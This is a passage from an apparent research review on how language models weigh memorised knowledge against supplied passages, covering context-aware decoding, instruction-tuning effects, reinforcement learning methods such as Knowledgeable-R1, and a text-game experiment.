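| Model and decoding | Model wrong, passage right | Model right, passage wrong | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary | 59.5% | 4.5% | 64.8% |
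| Llama 3 8B, context-aware | 21.8% | 0.8% | 21.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, adaptive | 75.0% | 33.3% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 89.5% | 1.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, context-aware | 25.8% | 0.3% | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, adaptive | 85.8% | 15.8% | 88.3% |

With ordinary decoding, both models almost never kept a correct memorised answer when the passage was false. They had very little memory bias to remove and already relied too much on context, and context-aware decoding made them rely on it even more.

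Jiang and colleagues' adaptive method compares the model's highest probability at each token with and without the passage. If the passage makes the model more confident, the method gives the passage more weight. Otherwise, it shifts weight back toward the model's memory. Confidence is only a rough guide to which source is right. The method recovered some correct memories, but on Natural Questions, where the passages are true, it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 60.4% to 48.4%.

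*Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) separated true and false contexts more cleanly by keeping each question fixed and changing only the facts supplied with it. When given a false context for questions it could answer without one, Llama 3.1 8B answered wrongly 19.9% of the time under ordinary decoding, 47.9% with context-aware decoding and 69.7% with AdaCAD, a variant that makes a larger adjustment when the context changes the model's probabilities more. The model gave the right answer only 11% to 13% of the time under all three methods, so context-aware decoding and AdaCAD had mostly replaced refusals to answer with wrong answers.

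AdaCAD had the best score when the context was right. It fails on false contexts because a large change in the probabilities shows that the context and the model's memory disagree, but not which one is wrong. With false contexts, the measure of change averaged 0.375 when the model's own answer was right and 0.367 when it was wrong.

Pham Van and Tran prove that no fixed rule can escape this trade-off. They score a method by its percentage of correct answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, with refusals counting as zero. If a share f of the contexts is right, then

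score = f × score on right contexts + (1 − f) × score on wrong contexts

A fixed rule's score is thus a straight line in f, the share of contexts that are right, and the best rule depends on f. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, methods that follow the context scored between 64 and 72 when the context was right and between −57 and −74 when it was wrong, while the model's memory alone scored about −1. At middle values of 68 and −65, following the context scores higher than memory alone only if more than about 48% of contexts are right.

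In their own system, the user estimates f, the share of contexts that are right. They trained it with one context in four right, or odds of 1 to 3. If the user expects three in four to be right, or odds of 3 to 1, the system multiplies the odds of every answer from the context by 9. An answer that had a 20% chance of being right then has a 69% chance, so the system gives it instead of declining to answer.

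Pham Van and Tran also tested the system on two collections unlike its training data. On ClashEval, where 89% of the documents had altered answers, the Llama version scored −29.1, 11.1 points above ordinary reading. A method that ignored the documents and often declined to answer did better, at −9.5. Better use of memory did not help on questions about housing law, where the models knew little. The Qwen version scored 2.0 on these, against 11.4 for ordinary reading.

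Adjusting a model's internal signals, for example by changing its attention heads, can make it favour either memorised facts or context, but someone has to choose which. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) added a fixed pattern to these signals, which raised the share of memorised answers from 15.9% to 86.5% on one set of conflicts. The reverse adjustment raised the share of contextual or distractor answers from 81.7% to 96.5%. A pattern derived from irrelevant context that contained no conflict still raised memorised answers to 74.0%, so much of the effect may come from making the model less sensitive to any context.

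### Instruction tuning that turns back toward memory

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found in *Context-Parametric Inversion* that instruction tuning, which teaches a base model to carry out requests, makes models rely more on supplied text at first, then less as tuning continues. They tuned Llama 2 7B on TULU, a general collection of instructions, and tested it throughout on passages that contradicted its knowledge. The share of answers that followed the passage rose from about 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%, while scores on standard tests kept rising. They saw the same rise and fall in Pythia and Mistral models and with two other collections of instructions.

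Goyal and colleagues use two kinds of training example to explain why a model relies more on the supplied text early in training and less later. In the first kind, the model needs the text, for example to rank players from a table of scores. In the second, it could answer from memory, for example when it is given a biography of Lionel Messi and asked which country he plays for. Early in training, the first kind causes most of the error, so training increases the model's attention to the text. Once the model has learned to use the text, the second kind contributes more of the remaining error, which the model can reduce further by relying on memory. Goyal and colleagues prove that this reversal occurs in a simplified one-layer transformer.

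They tested the explanation by removing different examples from Alpaca, another collection of instructions:

- They removed examples that mentioned countries or capitals, about 5% of the data. The model still turned away from false passages about capitals, so it had not merely memorised more of the tested facts.
- They kept only examples that came with some text, about 30% of the data. The fall remained, so a shortage of such examples was not the whole cause.
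- They removed the 25% of examples that the model could predict best without the text. The fall almost disappeared.

The last result also held for SQuAD and is good evidence for the explanation. However, the filter removed easy examples as well as redundant passages, and scores on standard tests were lower than with the full Alpaca data. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that context-dependent examples were rare in three instruction-tuning collections. Marking these examples during training improved performance on tasks that needed the context.

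Goyal and colleagues then enlarged Alpaca by 10% with swapped passages. The model followed altered biographies more often, but it was no better at following instructions to end a famous quotation with the wrong word. Its accuracy on SQuAD, where the passages are true, fell from 76% to 62%. The training therefore helped only with conflicts like those it contained, whereas in Longpre and colleagues' experiment accuracy on news questions rose. These tests did not measure whether relying more on context made the model worse at rejecting false passages.

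If the model had simply learned to copy from the text, we would not expect it to do worse on true passages, because copying would also work on SQuAD. One possible cause of the drop is a change in how the model writes answers. *Parameters vs. Context* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on knowledge conflicts can lead to empty, very short or incomplete answers.

Such training can also weaken other abilities. In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), fine-tuning Vicuna-7B on tasks that depend on supplied text made it more faithful to the text but reduced its instruction-following score by 37.9%. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues) found that models trained with supplied text stored and used less knowledge of their own. Any change in their performance on unfamiliar inputs could come from this loss of knowledge as well as from a weaker preference for memory.

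### Rewarding the right choice of source

Reinforcement learning can reward a correct answer whether it came from the supplied text or the model's memory. Knowledgeable-R1, the method in *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025), trains on equal numbers of true and false passages and rewards the factually correct answer. Some methods still reward only faithfulness to the supplied text, such as the one in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks* (2025).

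In ordinary reinforcement learning of this kind, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training favours those that score above the group's average. A model that nearly always follows its passage will seldom write the memorised answer, so training has few chances to reward it. Knowledgeable-R1 gets round this in three steps:

1. The model answers each question several times with the passage and several times without it.
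2. Training compares the rewards of both sets of answers. If an answer written without the passage scores above the average, training makes the model more likely to give it when the passage is present.
3. Training reduces the penalty for memorised answers that score below the average, so that the model does not stop using memory altogether.

The table gives average accuracy on three sets of questions with true passages and three with false ones.

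| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, true | Qwen2.5-7B, false | Llama 3.1 8B, true | Llama 3.1 8B, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, passage withheld | 28.0% | 28.0% | 31.8% | 32.5% |
| Untrained, with passage | 68.8% | 10.9% | 67.8% | 21.4% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78.3% | 24.2% | 80.1% | 38.8% |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 77.2% | 36.9% | 78.0% | 47.0% |

Knowledgeable-R1 scored 8 to 13 points higher than ordinary reinforcement learning when the passage was false, and 1 to 2 points lower when it was true. This is a much better tradeoff than context-aware decoding offers. But choosing better between the passage and memory cannot explain the whole gain over the untrained models, because the trained models did better with a false passage than the untrained ones did with no passage. Training probably also improved their recall or reasoning on questions of this type.

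The study also tested the models on two collections of multi-step questions not used in training. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 22.5% to 37.5% on the first and from 6.4% to 12.0% on the second, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 23.5% to 45.4% and from 8.2% to 14.7%. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced most of these gains. Compared with it, the study's method scored 3.6 points higher on the first collection and 0.3 higher on the second with Qwen, and 4.2 points higher on the first but 1.9 lower on the second with Llama.

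Knowledgeable-R1 made models more likely to keep a memorised answer when the passage contradicted it, yet performance on new collections rose slightly in most cases. These results do not fit a simple version of the second claim, since the improvement at least did not require less reliance on memory. The passages in those collections mixed useful and irrelevant text, so the models may have benefited from learning to ignore the irrelevant text.

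### A familiar action that stops working

A search found no studies that measured memory bias and over-commitment in the same models before and after an intervention. The closest is *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026), which trained small transformers on 9 million text games and then applied reinforcement learning. In a typical game, a key opens a chest 80% of the time. Occasionally the lock has changed, so the key never works and the player needs a hammer.

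If 5% of locks have changed, the probability that this one has, after k failures with the key, is

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^k)

This gives 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. If only one attempt remains, the hammer is better once the probability passes about 44%, so an ideal player tries the key twice and then switches.

Before reinforcement learning, the models chose the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two, almost exactly matching the probabilities. Afterwards, the figures were 10% and 77%. Training had made the models persist more after one failure, when persisting was the better choice, and less after two, when it was not.

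This happened only if the models already used the hammer often enough for training to reward it. When the switch appeared in at most 1 in 232 decisions after two failures in the original games, none of 90 training runs learned it, and the models became even less likely to switch. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned it at the 1-in-232 rate. Successful runs usually learned to switch for all nine rules tested, including some for which the model had hardly ever tried the new tool.

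The experiment cannot separate the two biases because both favour the key. A model that tries the key a third time may be following the memorised rule or repeating its own earlier moves. A test that separates them would need an earlier action that is both wrong and contrary to the memorised rule.

Context-aware decoding could provide such a test, but its effect would depend on which text the software removes for the second run. Suppose a model gives the right answer 80% of the time on its own, but only 50% when its earlier wrong reply is visible. If the software removes that reply as part of the context, then with a = 1 the right answer's probability falls to 20%, which makes over-commitment worse. If the software keeps the reply in both runs and removes only a document, the method strengthens the document's influence, not that of the earlier error. The original method keeps the words of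 the current reply in both runs, so it would not directly strengthen the influence of a wrong "yes" at the start of an explanation.
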